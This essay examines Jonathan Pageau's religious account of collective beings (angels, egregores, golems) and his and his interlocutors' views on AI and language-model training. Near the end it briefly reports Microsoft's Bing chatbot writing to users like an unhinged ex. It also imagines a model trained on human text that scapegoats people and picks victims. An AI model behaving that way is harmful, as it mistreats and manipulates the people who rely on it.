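# Jonathan Pageau on AI, egregores and collective spirits

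## Jonathan Pageau, angels and the word "egregore"

Jonathan Pageau (born 1975) is a French-Canadian carver of Orthodox icons who has become better known as a speaker. He grew up in Montreal, trained as a painter at Concordia University, and discarded his early work out of frustration with contemporary art. He then spent seven years in Congo and Kenya with a Mennonite charity, came home to study Orthodox theology, and from 2003 specialised in carved icons. Since 2017 he has published videos on religion and symbolism, and he hosts a podcast and website called The Symbolic World. He often talks with the psychologist Jordan Peterson and with John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto.

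Pageau uses the Bible's vocabulary of angels, principalities and demons to describe cities, companies, online crowds and AI systems, which most people would call institutions or technologies. He at first rejected the word "egregore", an occult term for a being that a group brings into existence, although it comes up so often in these discussions that a newcomer could easily think it was his. His reason for rejecting it helps explain the rest of his thinking.

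### A hierarchy of beings

Pageau holds that meaning is part of the world's structure and people discover it there. He sees a family or a ship's crew as a pattern that gathers many parts into one thing and gives them a common purpose. Each pattern sits inside a larger one, up to Christ, whom Christian theology calls the Logos, the divine Word that is the source of everything else.

Daniel Townhead and Kenneth Florence, two contributors to Pageau's website, studied his videos closely for a pair of 2022 essays, *The Symbolic World vs Egregores*. They found that he talks about higher beings in two ways. Sometimes he means the angels, the bodiless beings of Christian tradition, whose ranks include thrones, dominions and principalities. At other times he means a principle that unites parts into a whole, something like the spiritual identity of a city or an army. He uses both senses within ten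 minutes in *Gods, Angels and Demons*, his conversation with the Orthodox priests Andrew Stephen Damick and Stephen De Young. He first describes a principle that "condenses" into visible things, which sounds like Plato, then insists that the traditional view is more personal and that parts of reality have "principalities that are beings that are managing those things". Townhead and Florence doubt that he draws any hard line between the two.

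That blurring matters because an atheist can accept much of this if "the angel of the city" is a name for whatever organises a city, but not if it is a person with a will. Pageau seems to mean a person. When a listener asked whether the city account could also cover Gabriel, who speaks to Mary in the Gospel, Pageau replied in *How did Angel Gabriel Appear to the Mother of God?* that the angel with a city for a body is an image "to help you understand", and that higher beings have other ways of showing themselves. But he won't say that angels would exist without us, and in *Can Angels Exist Outside of Humanity?* he calls that "a bad question".

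He gave a similar answer about China. The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup had asked him whether the angel of China existed before the country did and would outlast it. Pageau recalled the question in The Symbolic World's *Egregores, AI and the Golem*, and said he didn't think it was the right way to see the matter. In his view, groups of people, from the Roman Empire down to coffee with two friends, exist to the extent that they exist in Christ. This is consistent, but it leaves open a sceptic's question about what a city would lack if it had its people, laws and habits but no angel.

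Other modern Christians have described institutions in this language. According to Experimental Theology's *Enchantment, Emergence, and Egregores* (2025), the lawyer and theologian William Stringfellow counted the Pentagon, the Ford Motor Company and the Olympics among the principalities. The same blog series quotes the theologian Walter Wink, for whom the angel of a church is the church's own inner side, so that angel and congregation come into being and pass away together. Townhead and Florence read Pageau as claiming more than Wink does, namely that the angels, including the fallen ones, exist before the human systems that embody them.

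### Where the word came from

"Egregore" comes from the Greek *egrēgoroi* ("wakeful"), which Experimental Theology traces to the Book of Enoch, an ancient Jewish text. The word refers to the Watchers, angels in the text who rebel against God, come down to earth, father giants with human women and teach people technical arts.

European magicians were interested in Enoch before they could read it. In the late sixteenth century, the Englishmen John Dee and Edward Kelley searched for the book, which scholars of the time believed lost, and held conversations with "angels" who promised to supply the text. They received a technical system of magic instead. Townhead and Florence note the irony, since Enoch is largely a story about angels who share knowledge they shouldn't. The practice of summoning spirits to get things done was therefore about two centuries old when the real book reached western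 Europe in the eighteenth century, and occultists applied its vocabulary to what they already did.

The word "egregore" entered occult writing in the nineteenth century. Townhead and Florence cite the French occultist Éliphas Lévi, whose *Le Grand Arcane* they date to 1868. In their account, an egregore was at first an entity or angel that an occult group brought into being as its servant, or as an expression of its will. They note that "brought into being" could mean either that the group made the entity or that it called up something already there. Most of the later argument about egregores, including Pageau's part in it, is about which of these is true.

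During the twentieth century the meaning widened to include forces that a group produces unintentionally, as well as servants it makes on purpose. Nationalism, Nazism and Communism were the obvious cases. The central text is *Meditations on the Tarot*, a work of Christian esotericism that Valentin Tomberg wrote anonymously. He defined the egregore as a demon that people generate through collective will and imagination, with Communism as his main example. Experimental Theology quotes him citing the first line of the *Communist Manifesto*, about the spectre haunting Europe, as if it announced the demon's birth. Tomberg also reported a belief among occultists that good intentions produce good egregores, so that a fraternity could raise a "group spirit" and rely on it as a magical ally.

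Tomberg was a Christian who believed in demons, yet he thought people had made this one. Townhead and Florence trace his reasoning to a problem about scripture. The Book of Enoch shows fallen angels as evil teachers and objects of worship, while the Book of Job shows Satan as a kind of prosecutor who tests human beings. Tomberg reconciled the two by supposing that the demons' role changed at the Flood. In his view, they then tempted people in general but were not tied to any particular movement or state, so only human beings could have created something like Communism.

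To support his view, Tomberg quoted the traveller Alexandra David-Neel, who had talked with a Tibetan hermit, Kushog Wanchen, about people who died suddenly while calling up demons. The hermit brought up *tulpas*, beings that a practitioner forms by visualising them, and suggested that they might, like children, separate from their makers and act for themselves. Mark Stavish, a writer on esoteric subjects, printed a fuller version of the passage in his book *Egregores* (2018), including an analogy that Tomberg had cut: if you live on dry ground away from a river, no fish will come near you, but if you dig a channel and a pond, fish will swim in. Townhead and Florence take this to mean that the practitioner attracts beings that already exist rather than creating them.

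It's a lovely find, but it supports less than they claim. They admit that the claim rests more or less on a single book. That book also quotes the Tibetan view that gods and demons acquired "a sort of real existence" from the thoughts of millions of believers, which counts against their reading. And Stavish, as they report him, treats the pre-existing being and the human creation as separate ideas, both with a history in Western occultism. So the evidence shows that the older meaning never died out, but not that people have it in mind when they use the word now.

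BJ Campbell, a commentator with no apparent occult background, brought the word "egregore" to a new audience in December 2021 through an interview on the YouTube channel Rebel Wisdom about Covid and how people make sense of events. He had noticed that people on social networks hand their moral judgement over to the network, and that the network's moral code keeps changing for no clear reason. He thought that no individual, organised group or algorithm decided on the changes. He used "egregore" for the thing that did, a group entity that emerges from the users, is partly an agent and has real power over them. The entrepreneur Jordan Hall had been using the word more loosely since at least September 2021, for all the ancient gods and for whatever fills the space that money and power open up.

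Christian commentators began discussing it within weeks. The pastor Paul VanderKlay responded to the Campbell interview in a January 2022 video. In February, The Belfast Podcast's *Egregor, Sons of God and the Spirits of the Age* (2022) responded to VanderKlay, describing the egregore as a demonic entity that emerges from groupthink and linking it to Enoch.

### Pageau's objection, and what changed his mind

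Pageau dismissed the idea on Twitter. According to Townhead and Florence, he objected that Campbell explains the egregore only from the bottom up, as something that emerges when people interact. Pageau thinks parts form a whole only if a principle from above also draws them into order, and that an explanation without that principle is still materialism, even if it uses supernatural language. He argued that a higher being is more than what emerges from a group of humans, just as a human being is more than what emerges from a collection of cells.

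Townhead and Florence wrote their two essays in response, in the spring of 2022. The first mostly takes Pageau's side and says he was right to be sceptical. But it also disputes his dismissal of the word, arguing that an egregore was originally a Watcher, and a Watcher is a fallen angel, so Pageau already believed in egregores under another name. In a talk on the Book of Enoch that April, Pageau had used Enoch's giants as a model for the huge collective systems of the present. The essay's argument is a bit quick, because the Greek root of a word doesn't settle what Campbell means by it, but it did make the word available to Christians.

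The second essay has the stronger case. Suppose, with Pageau, that Mammon (the New Testament's name for wealth as a rival to God) is at work in the New York Stock Exchange. If that exchange is Mammon itself, then London's presumably is too. Townhead and Florence ask why two parts of one being would act without coordination and have separate identities and aims. They conclude that the being is different from the human structure it works through, and that the structure needs its own name. They propose "egregore" for the kind of structure they call headless, a sprawling one such as a social network, where many spiritual influences mix and none is in charge.

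Pageau took the criticism well. He first responded publicly in a conversation with Hall and Vervaeke, part of which circulates under the title *What Are Egregores?* Friends had pointed out to him, he said, that some collective beings have a clear purpose and a chain of command, like a ship under a captain, while others seemed to have no head. His example of the second kind was the crowd in Tiananmen Square, where people would follow a new leader for an hour, then turn when somebody shouted from another direction. He said "egregore" might be a good term for that, and for the moral codes that flare up online. Vervaeke was willing to accept the word on stricter terms. He compared the crowd to a tornado, which organises itself but does nothing to seek out the conditions it needs to survive, and so in his view isn't an agent. Pageau still thought the crowd had a kind of agency, and called it demonic.

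He repeated the concession to Townhead and Florence in *Egregores, AI and the Golem* and thanked them for forcing him to think. He said "egregore" now made sense to him as a word for something that is not properly aligned towards a higher good, so competing intelligences colonise it. He also applied the word to his own work, saying that The Symbolic World has "an egregore aspect" to the extent that it tries to get attention for itself.

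This concession is modest, since Pageau still denies that anything emerges purely from below and has not adopted "egregore" as a general name for higher beings. One of the two essayists told him in the same conversation that the term isn't strictly necessary. By the end, Pageau had agreed that "golem" was probably a better word for things people build deliberately, such as Facebook and AI.

### Dating the conversations

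Pageau's position changed within a few months, so the order of these conversations matters, but the dates on his website are misleading. The site gives 7 November 2023 as the date for many older items, including the talk with Damick and De Young, the golem conversation, and two discussions with Vervaeke called *Collective Intelligence* and *Angels in Scientific Terms*. Pageau can't have recorded them then. The page for the talk with the two priests describes their podcast, *The Lord of Spirits*, as new, and they launched it on 11 September 2020 (Damick and De Young 2020, *Angels and Demons*). Townhead and Florence (2022) already cite that talk and both Vervaeke discussions.

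Pageau recorded the golem conversation between 11 and 28 June 2022. One of the guests says the story of LaMDA, a Google chatbot that an engineer at the company believed to be sentient, has "just been happening in the last week". That story broke on 11 June. Pageau also says that his talk with Hall and Vervaeke is "coming out soon", and it appeared on the podcast on 28 June as *Egregores, Mobs and Demons*.

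Pageau's fullest discussion of AI came later, in an early 2024 panel with Vervaeke, the philosopher D. C. Schindler and the host Ken Lowry. They discussed large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write and converse. They also discussed AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with what people intend and value. The panel was released as a podcast, *The Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, on 9 March 2024, and Climbing Mount Sophia's *Wisdom in the Age of AI* is a transcript of it. Pageau has continued to discuss AI since, and in December 2025 he released a conversation with the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist on AI, possession and mental illness.

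| Date | Conversation | With |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | *Gods, Angels and Demons* | Andrew Stephen Damick, Stephen De Young |
| November 2021 | *Collective Intelligence* | John Vervaeke |
| March 2022 | *Angels in Scientific Terms*, part 2 | John Vervaeke |
| 28 June 2022 (podcast release) | *Egregores, Mobs and Demons* | Jordan Hall, John Vervaeke |
| June 2022 (podcast release 8 July) | *Egregores, AI and the Golem* | Daniel Townhead, Kenneth Florence |
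| Early 2024 (podcast release 9 March) | *The Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* | John Vervaeke, D. C. Schindler, Ken Lowry |
| 18 December 2025 (podcast release) | *Artificial Intelligence, Possession, and Mental Illness* | Iain McGilchrist |

The transcripts of the 2022 and 2024 conversations are machine-made and don't label the speakers. In the golem transcript, a guest seems to say that Mark Stavish "isn't a cultist", but the words should clearly be "is an occultist".

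## How a group of people becomes an agent in Pageau's account

Pageau's explanation of how a group comes to act as one being is scattered across his talks, usually in answers to other people's questions. His simplest example is the ship's crew he described to Hall and Vervaeke in The Symbolic World's *Egregores, Mobs and Demons*. A captain sets the direction and manages the others, and everyone attends to the same telos (the purpose they are working towards), so the crew can "function as a body". The example covers only part of his account, but his other talks fill in most of the rest.

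### From a purpose to a body

If the ship is carrying grain to Lisbon, the voyage has that purpose before any particular sailor signs on. In Pageau's scheme, the purpose comes from above. It turns a dozen strangers into a crew and gives each job its point. The sailors attend to it by doing their jobs, as when the helmsman watches the compass and the cook makes the flour last. The captain turns the purpose into orders, and the crew carry them out with the help of a hull, sails and charts. Pageau calls this giving body to a higher being, which means that they supply the material through which it acts. The whole also acts back on the crew. For example, a sailor gets up at four in the morning because the ship's routine requires it, even if he would rather stay in his bunk.

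Townhead and Florence found that Pageau applies this pattern to sports teams, corporations, remote-controlled robots and cities. These have little in common except that each combines people with things people have made, often with one person at the head giving orders.

A city is harder to see as a body than a ship is, because nobody can take it in at a glance. In *How We Encounter A City's Principality*, Pageau says this is only a matter of size. There is space between a person's molecules, just as there is between the parts of a city, but we don't notice it because we deal with people at the human scale. He then imagines a resident who wants the city to fix a pothole and writes to the people in charge of the street, not the parks. Those employees follow the budget, the city's plans and the rules for building roads, so they're "not acting just as Joe and Jane" but are supposed to embody the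 will of the city.

The pothole is a good example because the man who fixes it may not care about that street. But budgets and job descriptions seem to explain everything he does, and it isn't obvious what an angel would add. Pageau answers that no part of the city contains its intelligence, and each part shows that intelligence only at its own level. He thinks people work the same way. Someone who comes at you with a knife sees a different side of you from someone who brings flowers, and neither sees the mind behind both sides.

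The last step, where the whole acts back on its members, is also why Pageau says that higher beings in some sense come before us. Asked about angels outside humanity, he said they couldn't exist without humans, yet in some ways they "pre-exist us", because they act on us from beyond the individual, as virtues and passions do. These claims are compatible if he means that envy, for example, existed before any given person was born, but not before there were people, though he doesn't spell this out.

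### Why attention isn't enough

Attention matters a great deal to Pageau. In *How Our Thoughts Relate to the Cosmic Principalities*, he describes a person's desires as "little gods" that fight one another for attention and resources until, with luck, the person aligns them under a single identity. He sees principalities as the same thing acting in the wider world. His published summary of his first talk on angels with Vervaeke lists "the way attention creates the world" among the topics.

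This leads easily to the idea that a group makes its own god by concentrating on it. The related idea that worship feeds the gods is very old. Townhead and Florence quote a line from the Brihadaranyaka Upanishad, an ancient Indian scripture, that compares people who maintain the gods to beasts that maintain a man.

In a 2019 conversation about levels of being, Pageau said there has to be "work coming down from above and from below". The work from below is emergence, in which people interact and form habits and structures. The work from above is emanation, the descent of a unifying principle that gives the parts their identity and purpose. Attention joins the two, but the members need a shared purpose to attend to, so twelve men in a drifting boat who only watch each other aren't a crew.

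The priest Andrew Stephen Damick made a similar distinction about worship. Townhead and Florence report that a caller to his podcast cited Pageau's link between worship and attention, and asked about the screens that now stand where households once kept their idols. Damick replied that worship requires attention but that attention alone is not enough. He contrasted looking at the image of a false god with putting food in front of it and eating some of the food. His co-host, Stephen De Young, saw more of a continuum. Townhead and Florence side with Damick, because otherwise they couldn't distinguish the active worship of a fallen angel from everyday behaviour.

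None of this shows that the purpose comes from above in the sense Pageau needs. The grain is going to Lisbon because a shipowner decided to send it there. The owner's purpose does reach the crew from above and organise them, but it comes from another human being. Pageau would presumably ask what larger pattern that purpose belongs to, and keep asking until he reached Christ. Someone who stops at the owner can accept the whole mechanism, including its top-down part, without believing in angels.

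Walter Wink kept the angels but dropped the heavenly hierarchy, treating a church's angel as the church's own inner side. Experimental Theology explains that he replaced the old picture of spirits above and people below with one in which institutions of every kind have an inside and an outside. He also thought that the people "would have no unity apart from the angel", so he didn't regard it as a mere label. This view is close to what Pageau says about principles and parts.

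Pageau and Wink therefore disagree less than it first appears. If Pageau means his flat "no" about angels without humans, then neither account includes spirits that nobody embodies. But Wink can say plainly that when a congregation dissolves, its angel is gone too. His version covers the ship and the city with fewer commitments, though it can't easily cover Gabriel, who brings Mary a message and has no congregation.

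If, as Pageau holds, every principle ultimately comes from Christ, it's hard to see where a wicked organisation gets its purpose. Traditional theology treats evil as a lack of good, not a thing in itself, so perhaps people make such purposes up, in which case some egregores would be human-made after all. Townhead and Florence answer, from Pageau's talk on the Book of Enoch, that these purposes belong to rebel angels, whom God created good and who existed before the systems that embody them. This keeps the rule that every group has something above it, but makes the rule very hard to test, since any group counts as evidence of an angel, good or fallen.

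### Aligned, parasitic and headless beings

Pageau gave the fullest version of his classification in The Symbolic World's golem conversation with Townhead and Florence. He says a being can be aligned with what is above it, as when a person in a family honours parents and king and worships Christ, so that each loyalty fits inside a larger one. He compares this to the Eastern idea that if the king is well in his heart, the kingdom will do well.

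Parasitic beings exist "in pride for themselves" and threaten the larger thing they depend on. An addiction, for example, can sustain itself and still kill the addict. Pageau's workplace example is a bureaucrat who uses the bureaucracy's resources purely for his own interest. He likens the parasitic pattern to an obsession, in which someone narrows down to a smaller and smaller good until it devours him. Headless beings, such as a mob or the moral codes that flare up online, have no real telos, or only approximations of one. Pageau compares them to a person who wants to do so many things that he can't do any of them.

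Pageau supports this by paraphrasing, from memory, the *Life of Moses* by Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop. In his paraphrase, things that think they have being of their own are really non-being, and true being comes from having one's roots in God. He concludes that anything that tries to exist for its own sake will look either parasitic or headless.

Pageau's test shifts between these conversations. With Hall and Vervaeke, he picked out the ship by its structure because it had a captain, a hierarchy and a clear purpose. With Townhead and Florence, the test is whether a being serves a higher good. A pirate ship passes the first test but fails the second. It may have a better captain and a more disciplined crew than the merchant ship it robs, but Pageau would have to call it parasitic because it lives by robbing others. That judgement is reasonable, but it means that nobody can work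 out a group's place in his scheme from its organisation without first knowing what is good.

The categories also overlap, because Pageau is describing tendencies more than separate kinds of being. He introduced the mob as a headless being and a few minutes later gave it as a social example of a parasitic process. He seems comfortable with this because he thinks everything with agency has one aspect that moves upward and another that tends towards "prideful existence".

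Pageau, who carves icons, finds the same tendencies in pictures of demons. Medieval artists painted demons as hybrids, part fish and part human with a tail, and he reads the mixture as a fairly exact description of something that has no definite identity but can still act on you, and that wants to feed off you until you die. He takes the hybrid body to show the confused identity, and the torture in these pictures to show the parasitism. This reading is attractive and explains why he calls a leaderless crowd demonic even when no one in it means any harm. But he offers no evidence that the artists had anything like this in mind.

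### Facebook and the Tower of Babel

Facebook is Pageau's main example of how a group changes from one condition to another. He told Townhead and Florence that it was wonderful in the beginning, when it was family members and friends from high school. About fifteen years later he saw "weird parasitic processes" and communities "narrowing into their own little weird idea". He compares this to a story about a genie in which you get exactly what you wished for and only then discover what the wish implied. He thinks reconnecting with old friends is a real but low good, and that the side effects followed because Facebook's makers treated it as good enough by itself. He says the company serves Mammon.

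Townhead suggested that the hardened structure of such systems deserved attention too, and mentioned the Tower of Babel. The essays describe how a social network prescribes behaviour through character limits and buttons for liking and sharing. Its algorithms partly determine what people see, and its users add cliques, follower counts and temporary values of their own. Townhead and Florence think such a structure may have no single spiritual principle, and they compare it to Babel because that lack of unity makes it unstable.

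Townhead and Florence use the tower of Babel to describe a system with too little unity, but Pageau took up the comparison to describe one with too much. He thinks the builders wanted to contain all being within their structure, and that such an ambition results in a rigid, tyrannical system. He contrasts this with the Orthodox liturgy, where the service book makes clear what should happen but the service itself is messy, because there is give and take between the levels. Both readings fit Genesis, since the builders start with one language and one project and end in confusion. A network that forces everyone into the same format while its users splinter into factions arguably fits the whole story.

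This is weaker as an explanation of what went wrong. Someone who had never heard of principalities could point out that Facebook sells advertising, advertisers pay for attention, and people attend to things that aren't good for them. Pageau would say that this is what serving Mammon looks like. He may be right, but then his account redescribes the business model. To show that the lack of a higher good caused the damage, he would need to compare Facebook with a network that had one and see whether that network fared better over time.

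### What counts as an agent

In *Episode 52* of the podcast Decoding the Gurus, which covers one of Pageau's talks with Vervaeke, the hosts ask whether demons are real creatures, shared patterns of thought, or both. Pageau's answer is roughly "both". This leaves open what a pattern must do to count as a creature, and Vervaeke has the most precise proposal.

Vervaeke requires a system to be autopoietic, or self-making, meaning it organises itself to seek out the conditions that produce, promote and protect its own existence. The crowd in Tiananmen Square fails this test. So does the tornado he compared it to, because a tornado will move onto terrain that immediately destroys it. Hall pointed out that the air at a tornado's edge helps keep the tornado going. Vervaeke replied that keeping a process going might be necessary for life but isn't sufficient.

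A bureaucracy may pass the test. Vervaeke gives the example of bureaucracies in Kafka's novels, which perpetuate themselves long after anyone remembers why. He is willing to call this kind of bureaucracy a "hyper agent", an agent above the level of individual people. He and Pageau therefore agree that some groups are agents and that agency requires something top-down, though Vervaeke seems to mean only that the whole steers its parts.

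Pageau and Vervaeke disagree about whether parasitic processes can be agents. Vervaeke, who coined the term "parasitic processing" with a colleague, says that such a process destroys the agency it depends on and so never becomes an agent itself. This doesn't seem to follow. A tapeworm lives at its host's expense but is still an organism. An addiction also does a good deal to maintain the conditions it needs, at least until the addict dies, and a Kafkaesque bureaucracy can ruin the country that pays for it. If the bureaucracy is an agent and the addiction isn't, something other than the damage they do must explain the difference. Vervaeke did call his distinction a continuum, and he and Pageau returned to the question of how beings come into existence in *What Is Spirit?* (Pageau, 2025).

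Hall objected that the intelligence people see in a mob belongs to its members. He asked the others to picture a rabbit that has just died. Bacteria and scavengers break down the energy its body had stored, but none of this activity is the rabbit's. If the thing that died consisted of people, its parts could still think, so an observer would see intelligent behaviour everywhere and credit it to the mob. Hall argued that the members are making smaller, more local choices, each doing what seems best from where he stands, and that together they use up what the larger whole had built. Vervaeke recognised crediting the mob as a category mistake.

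It's a good objection, and it applies to more than mobs. The captain and the helmsman can also think, and so can the woman at the city garage who reads the letter about the pothole. Pageau needs a reason to credit the ship or the city with some of that intelligence. His best cases are ones like the online moral codes, where the group seems to move people in a direction none of them chose. But thousands of people copying their neighbours could produce the same effect without anything above them thinking.

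### London, Mammon and the angel of China

Townhead and Florence accept that a human system can have intelligence and agency, in the sense that it acts as a unit and directs its energies towards an outcome. They doubt that this is enough to make it a being. Most people assume that a hammerhead shark has some kind of inner experience. Townhead and Florence ask whether London, Sony or the internet has one too, and they consider the question open. If nothing in London has London's experiences, it would make more sense to call the city a body that some being guides than a being itself.

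Pageau's remarks about the pothole contain the beginnings of a reply. We never observe another person's mind directly either, only a body and the sounds it makes, and we don't conclude that they have no mind. The comparison is fair up to a point, but each of us knows our own mind and can see that other people have bodies and brains like ours, which London does not have.

Their other objection takes the one about Mammon and the two stock exchanges a step further. If each exchange has its own spiritual principle, then either there was a heavenly prototype of the New York Stock Exchange (in conversation, one of them asked the same about Instagram), or several spirits combined to make a new spirit when the exchange opened. The second option is emergence again, and they complain that it has only moved from the material world to the spiritual one. They prefer to say that no single being is behind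 the exchange and that we give it its identity.

They also take an example from Mark Stavish's book, in which an occult school took its orders from a group of spirits. The individual spirits changed every few years, but the school carried on. Whether or not the spirits exist, a school that stays the same while its directors change can't be identical with any of them.

Pageau replied, in The Symbolic World's golem conversation, that they were looking for too much system. He doesn't think anyone will find a fixed list of principalities like Plato's forms, since the multiplicity at every level is "somewhat indefinite" and has its unity only in Christ. The angel of China, in his view, has being only so far as it participates in Christ. He joked about pagans who start with a god of the door and end up with gods of the handle, the hinge and the pin of the hinge. He grants that the pagans have glimpsed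 something, but thinks it's dangerous to pay too much attention to such little beings and that Christians do better to celebrate the saints.

This is coherent as spiritual advice, and it explains why he won't say when the angel of China began, but it doesn't settle the objections. Participation in Christ comes in degrees, so we might use it to judge how much being the two exchanges have, but not whether they are one being or two. It has no bearing on whether London feels anything. Pageau also gives no way to measure participation apart from judging whether a group serves the good. By that measure the pirates have very little being, even though they sail their ship perfectly well.

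## AI as a golem and as a form of divination

In Pageau's account, a ship or a city gets its agency from people who embody something above them. An AI system is harder to explain this way because it answers people but has no crew. Pageau has compared it to a golem and to a method of divination, which imply different sources for its apparent agency.

### Who or what animates the golem

Townhead suggested the word "golem" in The Symbolic World's conversation, and Pageau took it up immediately. In the legend he had in mind, a rabbi of Prague uses practical Kabbalah, a kind of Jewish magic, to make a protector for the city. In many versions, the creature gets out of control and the rabbi has to remove the divine name that animates it. Pageau thought "golem" fitted Facebook and AI better than "egregore" did, because a group of people programmed them. He also thought it was no accident that the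 story arose at the start of the modern age.

Some details of the legend suit language models even better. Techgnosis' *Burning Shore* points out that in many medieval accounts the golem gets its power from holy names on its forehead, so it runs on language. In one tale, Rabbi Loew tells it to fetch water and wakes to a flood, because it did what he asked and didn't know when to stop. Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" has the same plot, and Pageau often compares AI to it. He told the 2024 panel that a real sorcerer would never have woken the brooms. The apprentice does it because he lacks the wisdom to know why he shouldn't, and Pageau thinks our society is building AI for much the same reason. Pageau's *Artificial Intelligence, Possession, and Mental Illness* (2025), his conversation with McGilchrist late that year, has a chapter called "AI: The Modern Sorcerer's Apprentice".

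Townhead asked whether AI might be a body that something could fill, and whether it would be filled by a real being or only by a consciousness that people project onto the AI. Pageau said it wasn't clear whether the agency belonged to the objective hierarchy of beings or was "a projection of our own collective will".

Pageau took the same view of the interview with LaMDA, the Google chatbot. In his retelling, LaMDA's answers described a ball of glowing light and a fight with a creature in human skin that was destroying the other animals. He found this frightening. He suspected that the model had picked up the accusation from the human writing it was trained on, since people constantly tell one another that there are too many humans and that we are killing the animals. It didn't matter to him whether the story was a human fantasy or the machine's own answer.

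His explanation is plausible and doesn't require a spirit. But he read a lot into one story from one interview, by an engineer who already believed the chatbot was sentient. The story's plot, in which a monster attacks the animals until a hero steps in, is also common in children's books.

Later in the conversation, a speaker, apparently Pageau, mentioned an image generator that drew demons when given a made-up word. He guessed that the word sounded like Krampus, the horned figure of Alpine folklore, and that the program had drawn the closest match. This guess is sensible, and something similar could explain LaMDA's monster.

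Pageau said that AI gave him a glimmer of what the Book of Enoch is about. He reads the book alongside Genesis, where the descendants of Cain develop technologies to increase their power and protect themselves as their world fragments. From below, the story is about people who reach for higher patterns and try to turn them into weapons, and from above it is about angels who come down and take women. He called this "a perverse version of the song of songs", the biblical poem in which two lovers call to each other. He sees AI the same way. People want more power and efficiency, so they keep building a body that is more and more capable of receiving a pattern, even though they can foresee that it will tyrannise them.

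He told the panel that in Enoch this kind of contact between spirits and technology ends an age. Vervaeke replied that Noah, who is in the right relationship with what is ultimate, also uses technology to survive the flood.

Pageau moves freely between the golem and the Watchers, though they are different models. A golem has no life until its maker animates it, whereas a Watcher exists before anybody builds it a body. His belief that nothing emerges purely from below would fit the Watchers better, but his argument that people can only make things that derive from themselves fits the golem better.

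### Made or begotten

Pageau put that argument to the panel in Climbing Mount Sophia. He couldn't see how humans could make something that was not "a derivation of their own consciousness". So he thinks an AI system can only increase certain people's power or live as a parasite on human minds. He therefore rejects the idea that these machines are our children. A child comes out of our nature, while a machine is something we make, a distinction he finds throughout mythology.

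Vervaeke thought the argument relied too heavily on the word "make", since parents make their children biologically and then culturally, by bringing them up. He gave a better reply later, in answer to Schindler. For a long time only living things could fly, then engineers worked out aerodynamics. Nobody would say that an aeroplane merely simulates flight, since one really did take Vervaeke to Dallas. The engineers also learned that flight itself doesn't require a single mechanism for both lift and propulsion. Birds and insects use one for both, and early designers had assumed that a flying machine must too.

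This is a good answer to Pageau's general claim. An aeroplane owes its design to human minds but, as Vervaeke pointed out, it isn't parasitic on our own ability to fly. He conceded that today's language models are different, calling them a pantomime of intelligence that depends on how people have organised the data, what people find worth attending to, and human correction.

Pageau is right that a model's material all comes from people, but the model can still combine it in ways that none of them intended. His own argument about divination depends on this.

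Schindler said that flying is something a thing does, so making something that flies isn't the same as making a bird. He thinks intelligence is first of all a way of being, though people who discuss machine intelligence usually mean intelligent behaviour. He borrowed a distinction from the Christian creed, in which Christ is "begotten, not made". Living things beget one another and pass on a unity they already have, while a maker puts separate parts together. Schindler doubted that an assembled thing could have the unity that life and intelligence need. Following Aristotle, he connected that unity with reproduction: a bird eats to keep itself going and breeds to keep "birdness" going, and the same power does both.

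Vervaeke suspected a hidden vitalism, the belief that living things contain some extra ingredient. Because consciousness causes behaviour and behaviour changes consciousness, he didn't see how anyone could cleanly separate what a mind is from what it does. Schindler denied believing in any such ingredient and said he meant form as opposed to matter. Vervaeke accepted form if it meant a whole that constrains its parts, but he thought science could explain that, and he told Schindler that a human body is a society of billions of living things. He added that a neural network isn't assembled like a table but largely organises itself during training. In his view, language models fall between things we make and things that make themselves, but they lack real intelligence because everything they do is for us rather than for themselves.

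Schindler didn't rule that out. He said he was asking a question and could imagine something like an electronic version of cloning, which would take its unity from a living thing. Pageau seemed more certain that unity is given and can't be made, since even a car's makers have its purpose in mind before they gather the parts.

This brought Pageau back to his account of groups. When he plays basketball with friends, he knows what sort of body they are forming. With AI, he said, people are building the most powerful body that has ever existed and have no idea "what angel are we catching". Schindler made a similar complaint with a story about the media critic Neil Postman, who asked a car dealer what problem automatic windows solved. Vervaeke answered that a computer helps with all problems, as civilisation does, and that neither was built for a single purpose. That's a fair reply, although a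 machine that helps with every purpose will also help with bad ones.

### The divination argument

Vervaeke and Schindler agree that there is no intelligence without life. Pageau disagrees, saying that most traditional cultures recognised intelligences that aren't born, don't die, and run through human behaviour.

He came to this when Schindler asked whether a machine could ever read symbols. In the clip *What Kind of Intelligence Could Understand Symbolism?*, Pageau says he had been trying out ChatGPT and found it quite good at spotting analogies, because the language it learned from contains them. He didn't think it had any insight. He thought a person with insight could get something from its suggestions, but they would be gibberish to anyone else. He compared this to gematria, in which rabbis use calculations to find connections in scripture that ordinary reading misses, and then have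 to decide which make sense.

Pageau argues that motives no individual controls have run through human societies for a very long time, so the relations between words contain them. Ancient diviners had mechanical ways to reach such patterns. They would throw something and judge the random result. Pageau thinks training a language model works in much the same way. The model produces random combinations, people judge them, and after enough rounds the model becomes a technical means of reaching the patterns. But because people don't fully know what drives them, he sees "a great chance that we'll catch something without knowing what we're catching". He added that he doesn't understand the ancient practices.

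His first example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which for a short time after its release wrote to users like a paranoid or unhinged ex. Pageau thought old patterns were running through the model because its makers hadn't put the right constraints around it. This pattern was easy to catch because everybody recognises a crazy ex. He worries about patterns that people lack the wisdom to recognise, which could spread through society before anyone notices.

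His example is scapegoating. He says that human sacrifice appears in every civilisation, that groups form their identity partly by choosing someone to cast out, and that most people do this without knowing it. If people handed decisions to a powerful system that had absorbed the same habit, it might choose victims for them. Vervaeke replied that our language also contains the teachings of the Buddha, Plato and Jesus, who all undermined what he called the grammar of sacrifice, and that people could make sure these teachings reach the machines too.

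That reply exposes a gap in Pageau's argument. If human writing contains both the urge to scapegoat and two thousand years of sermons against it, we can't tell which a model will reproduce just from knowing that it learned from human writing. That depends on how people train it. Scapegoating is still a useful example because somebody could test for it by checking whether a model that helps settle disputes blames outsiders more than the facts justify. Pageau gives no example of this happening.

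Pageau says listeners who dislike the word "gods" can think instead of motives and patterns of intelligence that have been around for 100,000 years. Put that way, much of his argument is about how AI training works.

### What happens in training

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's description of how it trains the models behind ChatGPT. The company starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and fine-tunes it on good answers written by people or existing models. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and reward signals from various sources train it to favour those that score well.

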